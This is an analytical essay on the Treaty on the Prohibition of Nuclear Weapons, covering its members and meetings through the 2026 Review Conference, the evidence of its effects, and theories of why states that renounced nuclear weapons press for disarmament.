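Brazil and Egypt are still in the New Agenda Coalition, and both voted for the ban in 2017. Brazil, which helped lead the negotiations, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Eight years later, Brazil had still not ratified it, and Egypt had not signed.

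Domestic politics is the most likely reason Brazil has signed the ban treaty but not ratified it. Ratification needs the approval of Brazil's Congress, and the treaty has remained unratified under presidents of the right and the left, probably because few Brazilian politicians see it as urgent. Brazil has no nuclear ally, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco already bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, so neither an alliance nor fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour explains the delay. The ban treaty would also let Brazil go on refusing the Additional Protocol. As a signatory, Brazil must not act against the treaty's purpose, but it does not have a member's full duties or a vote at the treaty's meetings.

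Egypt has stayed outside the ban treaty mainly because of Israel. It objects to the Additional Protocol and the test-ban treaty on the grounds that it should not accept new limits while Israel remains outside the NPT, and this objection very probably applies to the ban too. Joining would add little to Egypt's promises under the NPT, but its signature is one of the few things it can still withhold. Egypt's refusals have not brought Israel any closer to joining the NPT.

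### The four that joined

Mexico and New Zealand ratified the ban treaty in 2018, South Africa in 2019 and Ireland in 2020. None of them relied on a nuclear ally or had a nuclear-armed rival nearby. Regional treaties already banned nuclear weapons from the territory of Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, so the ban treaty required little change from them.

New Zealand had lost its American security guarantee in the 1980s, so the United States could no longer threaten to withdraw it. Ireland is the closest comparison to Sweden because in 2019 both were EU members outside NATO with long records on disarmament. But Ireland is on the far side of Europe from Russia, and it had no fighter industry to protect.

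The founders of the New Agenda Coalition stood as follows eight years after the treaty opened for signature:

| Founder | What it had given up | Main obstacle to joining | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs | None | Ratified 2019 |
| Brazil | A secret military programme | Probably domestic politics | Signed 2017, not ratified |
| Sweden | Weapons research | Reliance on NATO and the United States | Not signed |
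| Egypt | The option, after considering a bomb | Israel's position outside the NPT | Not signed |
| New Zealand | American nuclear protection | None | Ratified 2018 |
| Ireland | The option, by treaty | None | Ratified 2020 |
| Mexico | The option, by treaty | None | Ratified 2018 |
| Slovenia | The option, by treaty | NATO membership | Not signed |

A state's present security needs predict whether it joined the ban treaty much better than what it had given up does, with Brazil as the exception. Sweden and Slovenia stayed out because they wanted the protection of a nuclear alliance, and Egypt stayed out because of a regional rival.

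The three countries that gave up inherited Soviet weapons partly fit this pattern. Ukraine, which has sought NATO membership, and Belarus, a close ally of Russia, are outside the ban. Kazakhstan is also Russia's formal ally, but it ratified the treaty in 2019. The Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, which gave the country a strong reason to support a treaty that promises help for victims of such tests.

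## The ban treaty in force and the evidence of its effects

The ban treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. When its first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to the UN News report *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (allAfrica, 2026). Only the 75 parties have accepted the treaty's full obligations. Campaigners usually quote the combined figure of 101, which is just over half the world's countries but fewer than the 122 that voted for the text in 2017.

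Growth in the treaty's membership has slowed a good deal. The treaty had 50 ratifications in October 2020 and 66 by June 2022, but it has gained only nine parties in the four and a half years since. Many of the states that could join without giving up much had probably done so by then. No nuclear-armed state has joined, nor has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia.

### The meetings of 2022, 2023 and 2025

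The treaty's members first met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. They condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit", without naming Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban States Solidify 2017 Treaty* (2022) calls this much stronger than anything American, British or French leaders had said. Those leaders could hardly have condemned implicit threats, because their own deterrence depends on one.

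The Vienna meeting also adopted a plan of 50 actions and set the disarmament deadlines that the treaty had left open. A nuclear-armed state that joins has ten years to destroy its weapons, which can be extended by up to five. A state that hosts another state's weapons has 90 days to have them removed. No state has yet had to meet either deadline.

At their second meeting, in New York in late 2023, the members began a consultation on states' security concerns, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Austria coordinated it. Nuclear-armed governments tend to defend deterrence on security grounds and treat the ban as a moral cause. In the consultation, the ban's members could reply that a nuclear war between other countries would threaten their own security.

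At the third meeting, in March 2025, the members chose South Africa to preside over the Review Conference. The chair asked for objections and saw none, according to a United Nations transcript.

### The first Review Conference

South Africa's ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, presided. UN News noted that his country had dismantled its own nuclear weapons programme. Mabhongo told delegates that the idea that nuclear weapons could be kept forever and never used "defies credibility". In 1998, the New Agenda Coalition had quoted the same phrase from the Canberra Commission.

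Campaigners had also drawn attention to renunciation that autumn. ICAN's *At the UN* (2026), an account of the General Assembly's opening week, discusses what disarmament means to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and features South Africa and Kazakhstan. It gives equal prominence to the Marshall Islands and Kiribati, where other countries tested theirs. Having given up its weapons therefore still brings South Africa recognition, and probably helped it get the presidency. But the presidency was an honorific role at a conference of states that had already rejected nuclear weapons, and it gave Mabhongo no bargaining power with states that had not.

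More countries took part in the ban treaty's review than in any of the three earlier meetings, according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, a message from ICAN's director (Parke, 2026). Campaign groups held more than 80 side events. Austria, Mexico and ICAN hosted one on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The conference ended on 4 December with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and calls on all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It also promises dialogue with states outside the treaty. The declaration lists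 several alarming trends, including talk that makes proliferation seem normal and moves to deploy new types of nuclear weapon, according to *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (Kawasaki, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's newsletter.

Supporters contrasted this consensus with the failure of the NPT conference in May. But consensus was easier for the ban treaty's members to reach, because they had no arsenals or nuclear ally's policy to defend.

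The decisions mostly concern the treaty's own work. One sets up a voluntary mechanism for international cooperation and assistance, and another is a work plan for persuading more countries to sign and ratify. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, an analysis on a personal blog, describes several other results:

- The treaty's Scientific Advisory Group, which has up to 15 members, became permanent.
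- Members adopted guidelines on helping victims that take account of age and gender.
- A new committee will continue work on an international trust fund.
- Indonesia will chair the next meeting, in late 2028.

### Help for victims, and the missing fund

Victim assistance is the part of the treaty that its members can carry out without any nuclear-armed state. BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) argues that how they do so will be critical to what counts as success for the treaty. This standard is reasonable but also convenient for supporters, since by that measure the treaty could succeed without eliminating any warheads.

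The need for assistance is large. The United States, Britain and France carried out 318 nuclear tests across the Pacific, according to FAS, an American research organisation. The fund would first pay for health studies in affected communities, and then for assistance based on their findings.

Members have been slow to create the fund. In 2023 they hoped to establish it at their next meeting. In April 2024 the chairs of the working group surveyed governments, researchers and affected communities, and concluded that there was enough interest for a substantive discussion of the idea (United Nations, 2025). At the 2025 meeting, members asked for another report before the Review Conference, where they postponed the decision again.

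In the meantime, the voluntary mechanism is supposed to match those who need help with those who can give it. Perera describes a database for this purpose, run by UNODA. It may well be useful, but it does not fund the help. Since every state that used or tested nuclear weapons is outside the treaty, the members would have to pay for damage they did not cause, and few of them are rich.

The General Assembly has also taken up victim assistance, which brings the testing states into the discussion. At its request, the UN held a one-day meeting on the subject on 1 September 2026, open to all UN members.

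### How stigma is supposed to change policy

Supporters expected stigma to influence the nuclear powers indirectly, in four steps:

1. **Law.** A treaty declares nuclear weapons illegal for its members, and as membership grows, other states come under pressure to accept the rule.
2. **Reputation.** Governments that keep the weapons, or rely on an ally's, find that other governments think less of them for it.
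3. **Money and public opinion.** Banks and pension funds stop financing the companies that make the weapons, and voters in democracies turn against them.
4. **Policy.** Allied governments withdraw from nuclear cooperation, which makes the weapons less useful and more expensive to keep, and nuclear-armed states eventually cut or abandon them.

The ban treaty is modeled on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, which show that a ban can influence a country that rejects it. The United States joined neither treaty, but for years it largely stopped using both weapons. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016 and partly blamed the political climate.

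The landmine and cluster munition treaties also show that governments will abandon a well-established stigma against a fairly minor weapon when they feel threatened. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania left the treaty that bans them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A new stigma against nuclear weapons is likely to be weaker still among governments that consider those weapons their ultimate protection.

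### Law and reputation

The ban has not changed the law for any nuclear-armed state. A rule can become customary law, binding even countries that never signed it, if states generally follow it and accept it as law. But a country that objects consistently from the start can usually stay exempt, and the five nuclear-weapon states objected in a joint statement in October 2018. They said that the treaty would not bind them and rejected any claim that it was helping to create customary law.

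There is better evidence that the treaty affects reputations, or at least that governments worry it might. In October 2020, when the treaty was about to reach 50 ratifications, the United States wrote to countries that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. The letter suggests that Washington thought the treaty mattered at least somewhat. But writing it took little effort, so it does not show that the treaty was having much effect.

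Supporters also point to the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022, where leaders declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Six nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, and the wording resembles the Vienna declaration of five months earlier. The ban's members may have helped make this language familiar. Russia's threats over Ukraine are a simpler explanation, because they gave Western governments and several of Russia's friends a reason to want such a statement. The G20 statement did not stop Russia from loosening its nuclear doctrine two years later.

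The treaty's clearest influence on the wider UN has been scientific. Its advisory group recommended a new international study of what a nuclear war would do, and in 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed it to the General Assembly. The Assembly created an independent panel, although Britain, France and Russia voted against it. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of physicians, calls the panel's work the first comprehensive UN study of the subject in nearly four decades. The panel's findings may embarrass governments with nuclear weapons, but the panel cannot require them to do anything.

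Meanwhile, several European governments have become more open about nuclear deterrence. Sweden and Denmark, for example, publicly accepted Macron's offer of nuclear talks, which suggests they were not ashamed to do so. Stigma may still be growing in the countries that have joined the ban, but most of them already disapproved of nuclear weapons.

### Money

PAX and ICAN count the banks, insurers and pension funds with significant ties to companies that make nuclear weapons. This number should fall if the ban is driving investors away. It fell from 306 in 2022 to 287 in early 2024 and 260 in early 2025. But the latest figure, which Sanders-Zakre of ICAN cited in 2026, is 301, almost as high as in 2022.

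The count is a rough measure. It depends on which companies PAX and ICAN include and how large a tie has to be to qualify, and it gives a small pension fund the same weight as a giant asset manager. It also doesn't show why an investor left. Some exclusions are older than the treaty. Norway's government pension fund, for example, began dropping makers of nuclear weapons in the mid-2000s under Norway's own ethical rules.

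The best evidence of the treaty's influence comes from ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in Europe. In January 2018, six months after states voted to adopt the treaty, ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies involved in nuclear weapons. The timing suggests that the treaty helped, although Dutch campaigners had been lobbying the fund for years.

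Since 2022 the incentives have mostly favoured investing in arms companies. European governments are spending heavily on defence, arms companies' shares have risen, and officials have been encouraging investors to buy them. In 2025 the European Commission listed the weapons that count as prohibited under its sustainable finance rules: landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. These are all banned by treaties that most EU states have joined. The list leaves out nuclear weapons because most EU states have not joined the nuclear ban. A ban can therefore influence investors through regulation only after governments have accepted it. In Europe, only Austria, Ireland, Malta and a few very small states have accepted the nuclear ban.

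Even large-scale divestment might have little effect on a nuclear arsenal. Companies that build missiles and submarines sell to governments that will pay what the work costs. In Russia, China and North Korea, the state owns or controls the manufacturers, so foreign pension funds have few investments in them to sell.

### Public opinion

In polls, most people in several allied countries favor a ban, but how firmly they hold that view is what matters for policy. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons have tested this with survey experiments, showing randomly chosen groups different messages and comparing their answers.

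Their American study, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,219 people. Some respondents read arguments against the treaty like those the US government makes, and some learned that groups of other people opposed it. The arguments reduced support. Learning of other people's opposition also reduced it, but only among respondents who had not read the arguments. Support among Americans therefore looks fairly easy for a government to weaken, either by arguing against the treaty or by publicizing other people's opposition to it.

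The same three researchers found much firmer support in Japan. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) reports a survey of 1,333 people, of whom about 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent were opposed and 7.3 per cent were undecided. The experiment again exposed some respondents to policy arguments and social pressure against joining, but most people still supported the treaty.

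Support among Dutch respondents was more conditional. *When do the Dutch want to join the nuclear ban treaty?* (Michal Onderco and colleagues, 2021) found that it depended heavily on whether NATO allies and nuclear-armed states would join too. The Dutch government's position is similar, but the treaty cannot meet this condition for now.

All three studies measure attitudes to joining the treaty. None shows that the treaty has made people think worse of nuclear weapons, which is what the theory of stigma requires. To test that, researchers would need to compare people's opinions of nuclear weapons before and after they learned of the ban, or track those opinions over several years in countries that joined and countries that did not.

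Events have also moved opinion more than the treaty has. In June 2022, the month of the Vienna meeting, a poll for the German broadcaster ARD found for the first time that a majority, 52 per cent, wanted American nuclear bombs in Germany to stay or increase in number. A year earlier most Germans had wanted them gone, and the obvious cause of the change was the invasion of Ukraine.

Japan is the hardest case for the theory, because public support for the ban was large and resistant to persuasion, and the government still ignored it. Few Japanese voters seem to choose a government because of the ban. On 24 November 2026 the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced that Japan would not observe the Review Conference. He argued that disarmament could not succeed unless nuclear-armed countries took part, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference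 as Observer*. Japan is also debating whether to relax its long-standing principle of keeping nuclear weapons out of the country. Kawasaki links this debate to a new American nuclear cruise missile that might one day be based in East Asia.

### Allies and nuclear-armed states

Umbrella states' attendance as observers was the supporters' best early sign that the treaty could affect policy. Observers have no vote and accept no obligations, but a NATO government that sends one treats the treaty as a legitimate subject of discussion, and Washington had advised against doing even that.

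| Meeting | NATO members observing |
|---|---|
| Vienna, June 2022 | Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway |
| New York, late 2023 | Belgium, Germany, Norway |
| New York, March 2025 | None |

Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, has been more consistent. It observed all three of these meetings, and Kawasaki reports that it was sending the deputy speaker of its lower house to the Review Conference. Perera counts 46 observer states at the conference, but a high total is weak evidence of the treaty's effect on nuclear policy unless it includes countries that take part in nuclear deterrence.

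Observing did not make allies less willing to take part in nuclear deterrence. The German government sent observers to Vienna in 2022 and decided the same year to buy American F-35 aircraft so that it could continue to carry American nuclear bombs in a war. Attending may have substituted for changing policy, because it satisfied supporters of disarmament within the governing parties without altering any military plan.

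No one has shown that the treaty led any nuclear-armed state to reduce its arsenal, change its doctrine or cancel a weapon. The closest thing to a policy change came at the start of December 2026, during the Review Conference, when the French National Assembly voted to expand support for people harmed by French nuclear testing in Algeria and French Polynesia, as ICAN reported. The treaty requires this kind of support from its members, but France is not one of them.

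But the treaty was probably not the main reason. Polynesian politicians and veterans had been demanding better compensation since long before 2017, and a French parliamentary inquiry into the Polynesian tests had called for reform in 2025. The international attention to victims may have helped them a little. The vote also did not change France's plans for its nuclear weapons, which Macron wanted to give a larger role in Europe.

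Supporters reply that five years is too short to judge the ban. Other campaigns against accepted practices, such as the one against slavery, took generations, and the war in Ukraine has made this an unusually bad period for disarmament. Both points are fair, and nobody can know whether European governments would have moved even further towards nuclear weapons without the ban. But if supporters can always ask for more time, their theory can't be tested, so it should at least predict some early signs. The most promising signs were the attendance of allied observers and a fall in the number of investors. Both appeared by 2022 or soon after, and both have since largely reversed.

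### Whether the ban harms the NPT

The nuclear-weapon states complain that the treaty achieves nothing, because no country with nuclear weapons will join, and also that it is dangerous. In their 2018 statement, the five states argued that it contradicts and could undermine the NPT, and the United States repeated the warning in its 2020 letter. The two complaints do not fit together very well. A treaty could in principle be useless for disarmament and still do damage elsewhere, but critics who argue this need to show the damage.

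They suggest three ways this could happen. Governments could put their effort into the ban treaty and neglect the NPT. The dispute between the ban's supporters and opponents could make agreement at NPT conferences harder. Or a state could leave the NPT and claim that belonging to the ban treaty, which has less demanding inspection rules, was enough.

The third has not happened. No member of the ban has left the NPT in favour of it, and a state that did so would not gain the right to build a bomb. There is little sign of the first either. The ban's members declared strong support for the NPT in 2022 and appointed Ireland and Thailand to work on how the two treaties fit together. At the NPT conference of 2026, the New Agenda Coalition, most of whose members have joined the ban, was still submitting detailed proposals.

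The second is harder to rule out, because voting records do not show bitterness. But if the ban had made NPT conferences fail, it should have been among the main disputes on the final day, and it never has been. The 2015 conference broke down over the Middle East, before negotiations on a ban had begun. The 2022 conference broke down over Ukraine, and the 2026 conference over Iran.

The five nuclear powers had removed most of the specific disarmament commitments by the last of the 2026 drafts, but a reference to the ban treaty remained, according to the United Nations. Inter Press Service notes that the draft mentioned the treaty only briefly and did not discuss what it requires. The nuclear powers could evidently accept a brief mention, and the treaty's supporters did not block the text to get more.

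The longer record also weakens the critics' case. Five of the nine NPT Review Conferences held before the ban existed ended without agreement on a substantive document. Both conferences held since have failed too, but two failures are too few to show a change, particularly when each had its own obvious cause.

A milder version of the criticism is more plausible. The dispute over the ban used up time and goodwill. It also pushed sympathetic NATO governments, which had often helped find compromises at NPT conferences, to defend deterrence more openly. The United States' 2016 warning to its allies contributed to that shift as much as the treaty did. Supporters could add that those governments had been mediating for decades and that most of the resulting promises were broken anyway.

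The ban has also failed to help its members within the NPT. Some supporters hoped that the nuclear powers would offer more in the NPT to stop countries from turning to the ban. By May 2026 about a hundred states had signed or joined the ban, but the five nuclear powers still deleted nearly everything the New Agenda Coalition had asked for. They had less reason to make concessions once the ban was in force, because its supporters could no longer threaten to turn to it and had stayed in the NPT.

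## What the nuclear cases have in common and where they differ

Between 1995 and 2026, the renouncing states and their partners ran four main campaigns to press the nuclear powers to disarm. The texts they won grew stronger, from a list of principles to a complete ban, but the nuclear powers were less and less involved in them.

| | 1995 | 1998–2000 | 2010–2017 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
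| What they could cite | The NPT bargain and South Africa's six dismantled bombs | The NPT bargain and the World Court's opinion | Harm to people everywhere, and broken promises | The ban treaty, harm to victims, and South Africa's example |
| What they could withhold | Votes for permanent extension | Consent to a final document | Little that the nuclear powers needed | Little that the nuclear powers needed |
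| Forum | NPT conference deciding by majority | UN General Assembly, then an NPT conference deciding by consensus | Humanitarian conferences, then the General Assembly | Meetings of the ban treaty's members |
| Allies | Canada, and the United States on permanence | Middle Powers Initiative and some hesitant NATO governments | ICAN, Austria, and Norway until 2013 | ICAN and communities harmed by nuclear tests |
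| What they won in words | Principles, stronger reviews and a Middle East resolution | The unequivocal undertaking and the thirteen steps | A complete ban, for those that join | Declarations against nuclear threats and deterrence |
| What changed in arsenals or policy | Faster work on a test ban, which never took effect | Perhaps small British and French cuts | No arsenal, and NATO allies became more hostile | No arsenal, and a few NATO observers who later stopped coming |

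Four explanations fit parts of this record. Renunciation may have given these states moral authority, or they may have been seeking status, resisting an unequal order, or bargaining with their votes. Several explanations can apply to the same government, but each predicts something different.

### Moral authority

If giving up nuclear weapons gives a state moral authority, the states that gave up the most should have the most influence. South Africa should achieve more than Ireland, and states that never had a weapons programme should follow rather than lead.

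Little in the record suggests that giving up nuclear weapons gave a state a larger role in pressing for disarmament. Ireland took part in the private talks of 2000 on equal terms with South Africa, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did not take part. Ritchie and Egeland list the 16 signatories of the first humanitarian statement in 2012, among them Costa Rica, the Philippines and the Holy See. South Africa was the only signatory that had built a bomb, though Egypt and Switzerland had once considered building one.

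In *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa*, Das (2022) studied how campaigners against apartheid put moral pressure on Pretoria to give up its nuclear weapons. In her account, people may credit an actor with moral authority because it has expertise, is neutral or stands for an ethical principle. None of these requires having owned a bomb. Moral claims can help change policy if the government shares the values behind them, or if campaigners can appeal to an outside audience, such as a court or an electorate, that will hold the government to account.

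The renouncing states have rarely had either advantage. Governments that believe deterrence prevents war think their own policy is the moral one. The World Court could only give an advisory opinion. Most Japanese voters favour the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but they have not made their government join it.

South Africa also used its record outside the disarmament talks. In February 2003, President Mbeki announced that a team of South African disarmament experts would go to Baghdad to share their experience of eliminating weapons under international supervision. No other country could offer quite the same experience, and Mbeki hoped it would help to avoid a war. Saddam Hussein accepted the offer, but the United States and its partners invaded Iraq a few weeks later.

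In 2009 South Africa nominated Abdul Minty to lead the IAEA, but he lost to a Japanese diplomat. Van Wyk thinks the South African government underestimated the interests of the nuclear-weapon states. South Africa had a moral claim because it had destroyed its own bombs. Japan was under American nuclear protection, but it had a moral claim too, as the only country attacked with atomic bombs.

South Africa's record was also less clean than its diplomats implied. Some of its citizens had worked with the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several countries. The government was not involved, but van Wyk considers the affair a serious embarrassment. A South African research reactor also ran on weapons-grade uranium until 2009, despite several appeals from the IAEA.

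### Status

Van Wyk offers a more practical explanation of South Africa's behaviour, which she calls niche diplomacy. A middle-sized country specialises in a subject where its expertise brings the largest return. South Africa gained prestige, trade opportunities and leadership posts. If she is right, a state will press for disarmament when doing so raises its standing, and will hold back when it might lose those rewards by pressing.

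*The Struggle for Abolition* (Egeland, 2025) argues that non-nuclear states wanted a different kind of status, which was to be recognised by the nuclear powers as equals. Egeland's Oxford thesis, *The Road to Prohibition* (2017), sets out the argument in detail. The NPT divided legally equal countries into two classes, and the non-nuclear states could accept this only as a temporary arrangement. Article VI allowed them to think of themselves as "equal in waiting", a phrase from *The Struggle for Abolition* that Egel (2025) quotes in *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*. Egeland knows the subject well but is not a neutral observer, because he learned about disarmament diplomacy at an Oslo institute that received Norwegian money to support the humanitarian campaign.

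Egeland's best evidence is behaviour that self-interest alone does not explain well. In the 1990s the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, admitted 27 new members and grew to 65. Each new member gained a veto, so the enlargement could only make agreement harder. Egeland concludes that the applicants wanted above all to be included.

He also points out that non-nuclear states have usually criticised the five recognised nuclear powers more than India, Pakistan or Israel, although an Indian warhead is just as deadly as a British one. He attributes this to the NPT, which made the inequality with the five a matter of law. A simpler explanation is that the five had signed a promise to disarm, which critics could quote against them, and the other three had not. But the New Agenda Coalition's first declaration addressed all eight states that then had nuclear weapons or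 were close to having them.

Sweden is harder to explain with Egeland's view that disarmament diplomacy is a search for recognition. Egel asks why Sweden gave up its leading role while Mexico kept pressing, when neither had received the recognition it supposedly wanted. Sweden did vote for the ban treaty, contrary to what Egel says, but her question does not depend on that.

Egeland argues in his thesis that the NPT's most important division was between states that could rely on nuclear deterrence, whether their own or an ally's, and states that had to forgo it entirely. When Sweden joined NATO, it moved from the disadvantaged group to the privileged one. But it joined because it feared Russia, so security explains the change better than a wish for recognition does.

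A narrower theory, that each country mostly wants status for itself, also has trouble explaining the request for the World Court's opinion. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Mexico promoted the request while hoping for a larger role in the UN Security Council. But the five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's permanent members and can veto any change to its membership, so annoying them could have hurt the four countries' chances.

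### Resistance to an unequal order

Ritchie and Egeland describe the humanitarian campaign as resistance by weaker states to rules that allow only a few countries to have nuclear weapons. They expect such states to look for new forums, gather as many supporters as they can and argue in terms of justice. Their theory fits the campaign from 2010 to 2017 very well, but they built it on that campaign, so it needs testing on others.

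The request to the World Court is a good test because different people organised it two decades earlier. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly voted by 73 to 40, with 10 abstentions, to ask the Court whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. The nuclear powers objected that health ministers had no authority to ask. Non-aligned states then proposed that the UN General Assembly ask a broader question, which covered threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as using them.

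According to Egeland, several nuclear powers reportedly sent delegations to non-aligned capitals and threatened to withdraw aid or cancel trade deals. A Swedish official said that in 20 years at the UN he had never seen "such supreme power politics" used so openly. The sponsors withdrew the resolution, but the pressure angered them. They brought the resolution back in 1994 and won by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions.

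Egeland concludes from this and similar cases that pressure from the nuclear powers tends to succeed when most states still trust the nuclear order, and to backfire when they have lost confidence in it. The events of 1998 fit this rule poorly. Confidence was low, but Slovenia still left the New Agenda Coalition and several eastern European governments voted against its resolution. These governments wanted to join NATO or the EU. Whether pressure backfired seems to have depended at least as much on what a government hoped to get from the countries applying it as on confidence in the nuclear order.

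Resistance does explain some campaigns that could not have succeeded as bargaining. In 1991 non-aligned states called a conference to turn the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground explosions, into a complete ban. A hundred of the treaty's 117 members attended and only two opposed the change, but those two had vetoes, so the conference had no chance of adopting it. The sponsors wanted to show how isolated the opponents were and to get a test ban back onto the agenda.

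The timing of protest is less convincing evidence. Egeland finds bursts of new initiatives in 1975–1978, 1991–1999 and 2012–2017, each during what he calls a crisis of legitimacy. But when the United States abandoned several of the thirteen steps soon after 2000, very few new initiatives followed for a decade. Egeland suggests that diplomats blamed George W. Bush personally and kept trusting the NPT until Barack Obama also disappointed them. He may be right, but his theory is weaker because it needs a special explanation for the most obvious set of broken promises.

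South Africa's decision in 1995 also counts against the theory, because its government helped make the NPT permanent even though it thought the nuclear order was unequal. Norway's role fits the theory poorly too, because Norway is a rich NATO member and paid for much of the early resistance.

Egeland argues that new forums and promises restore confidence in the NPT and may therefore help preserve the inequality they were meant to end. This is plausible for 1995, when the non-nuclear states gave the nuclear powers a permanent treaty in return for a list of principles. He thinks the ban treaty may break this pattern because it rejects the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

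Results may never settle whether resistance is worthwhile, since some of those involved value it for its own sake. Ray Acheson, an influential campaigner for the ban, cited the novelist Albert Camus to argue that people have a duty to revolt even against overwhelming odds. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, however, writes in an endorsement of Egeland's book that nuclear weapons have kept their strategic importance but that resistance has "undoubtedly" made them less legitimate. He cites the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, which again called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Several governments at the summit were building new nuclear weapons at the time, so the loss of legitimacy has had little practical effect so far.

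### Bargaining

If the bargaining explanation is right, non-nuclear states will win promises when the nuclear powers need their votes, but the promises will be easy to make and the nuclear powers will neglect them after the vote. This explanation doesn't depend on a theory of morality or recognition.

The nuclear powers seem to have made disarmament promises when they needed something from the states that had renounced nuclear weapons. They needed signatures, votes or consent when Article VI was drafted, when the NPT was permanently extended and when the thirteen steps were agreed, and each time they accepted language with few deadlines. They have made no comparable promise since 2010, a period in which the renouncing states have had little to offer or withhold.

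In 2000, the nuclear powers may have faced a larger threat than a failed conference. Richard Butler, a former Australian disarmament ambassador, recalled "credible corridor discussion" that a bloc of non-aligned states might leave the NPT. Egeland thinks the nuclear powers accepted the thirteen steps partly to prevent this. But corridor talk is weak evidence, and leaving would have damaged those states' own security.

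The history of the test ban suggests that a tougher bargaining position can help. At the 1985 Review Conference, the non-aligned states accepted mild wording on a test ban and got nothing in return. In 1990 they refused a compromise and let the conference fail, and in 1993 the United States agreed to negotiate. Egeland concludes that confrontation did more good than compromise. But by 1993 Bill Clinton had replaced George H. W. Bush, and some nuclear powers had little need for further tests. The vote on extending the NPT was also two years away, which gave the United States a reason to make concessions regardless of what had happened in 1990.

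Bargaining explains the aims of these campaigns less well. A state concerned only with its own security would probably ask for things it might get, such as stricter inspections of its neighbours or a binding promise that nobody would attack it with nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states did ask for such promises, but they pushed much harder for abolition. They also gave up a chance of talks on binding promises when they blocked agreement in 1990.

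Egeland admits that some governments may support abolition because they do not expect it to happen, which lets them look principled at home and abroad while great-power deterrence continues. He doubts that this explains the more active states, which put more work into disarmament than they would need to for appearances, but he says that only detailed studies of individual countries could settle the question.

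On balance, bargaining best explains when the renouncing states won promises and why those promises were modest. It cannot explain why these states kept pressing after they had little left to trade, or why they wrote a treaty they knew the nuclear powers would reject. Anger at an unequal order and a wish to be treated as equals explain both better.

### What having renounced added

States clearly did not need to have given up a weapon or a weapons programme to lead a campaign, since four of the six states that led the way to the ban treaty had none to give up. Whyte credits the campaign's success to other resources, including more than 50 expert working papers and the support of over 3,000 scientists. She also thinks diplomats from small countries have a hidden advantage, because their governments cannot afford a specialist for every subject, so the same person often covers several and notices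 connections that specialists miss.

Hach (2025), in *Rule & Resistance in the Nuclear Order*, likewise attributes the ban to an alliance between non-nuclear states and civil society. Any non-nuclear state could have joined that alliance, whatever its nuclear history.

South Africa had to give up its bombs to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it could vote in 1995 only because it had joined. But its vote counted the same as every other member's. Its nuclear past probably also made other states more willing to listen to its diplomats and gave those diplomats useful technical experience.

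No account of these negotiations identifies a concession that a nuclear power made because the country asking for it had disarmed. There may have been one, since some archives are closed and governments do not always record why they made concessions. South Africa is also a poor test, because it disarmed just as apartheid was ending, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

South Africa's example has another weakness as an argument to the five. Egeland notes that every country that has given up nuclear weapons so far was one that the NPT did not allow to have them. He takes this as a sign that legal rules can encourage disarmament, which he counts in favour of the ban. But the five can reply that South Africa was complying with a rule that has never applied to them.

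### Chairs, seats and offices

An honorific role could restrain a critic. The holder might soften its demands to keep the post, or a chair might have to act for everyone and stop speaking for its own side. But the role could also give the critic control of a draft and an audience for its views.

As a chair in 2000, New Zealand's Clive Pearson softened his draft to accommodate the nuclear powers, but it still called for the accelerated negotiations that the New Agenda Coalition wanted. The coalition lost little by having a member in the chair, because Mexico spoke for it.

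The voting rule seems to matter more than the honour of presiding. Do Hung Viet, the president of the 2026 NPT conference, had to satisfy every government, whereas Whyte could put a strong treaty to a vote in 2017. She had more freedom than Viet mainly because the nuclear powers had stayed away, but their absence also left her with no authority over them. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa had the same advantage and limitation at the ban treaty's Review Conference.

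South Africa best supports the view that rewards restrain a state. It supported the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and regained its seat on the IAEA's board that year. Van Wyk finds that it has usually preferred cooperation to confrontation since then. In 2010 it also took on hosting and leading the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which monitors compliance with Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone.

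But South Africa still pressed for disarmament after it got its seat on the board. Three years later it helped found the New Agenda Coalition, and it became one of the leaders of the ban campaign. Its honours may also have been a result of its cooperation rather than a cause, because governments tend to give posts to countries they already find easy to work with.

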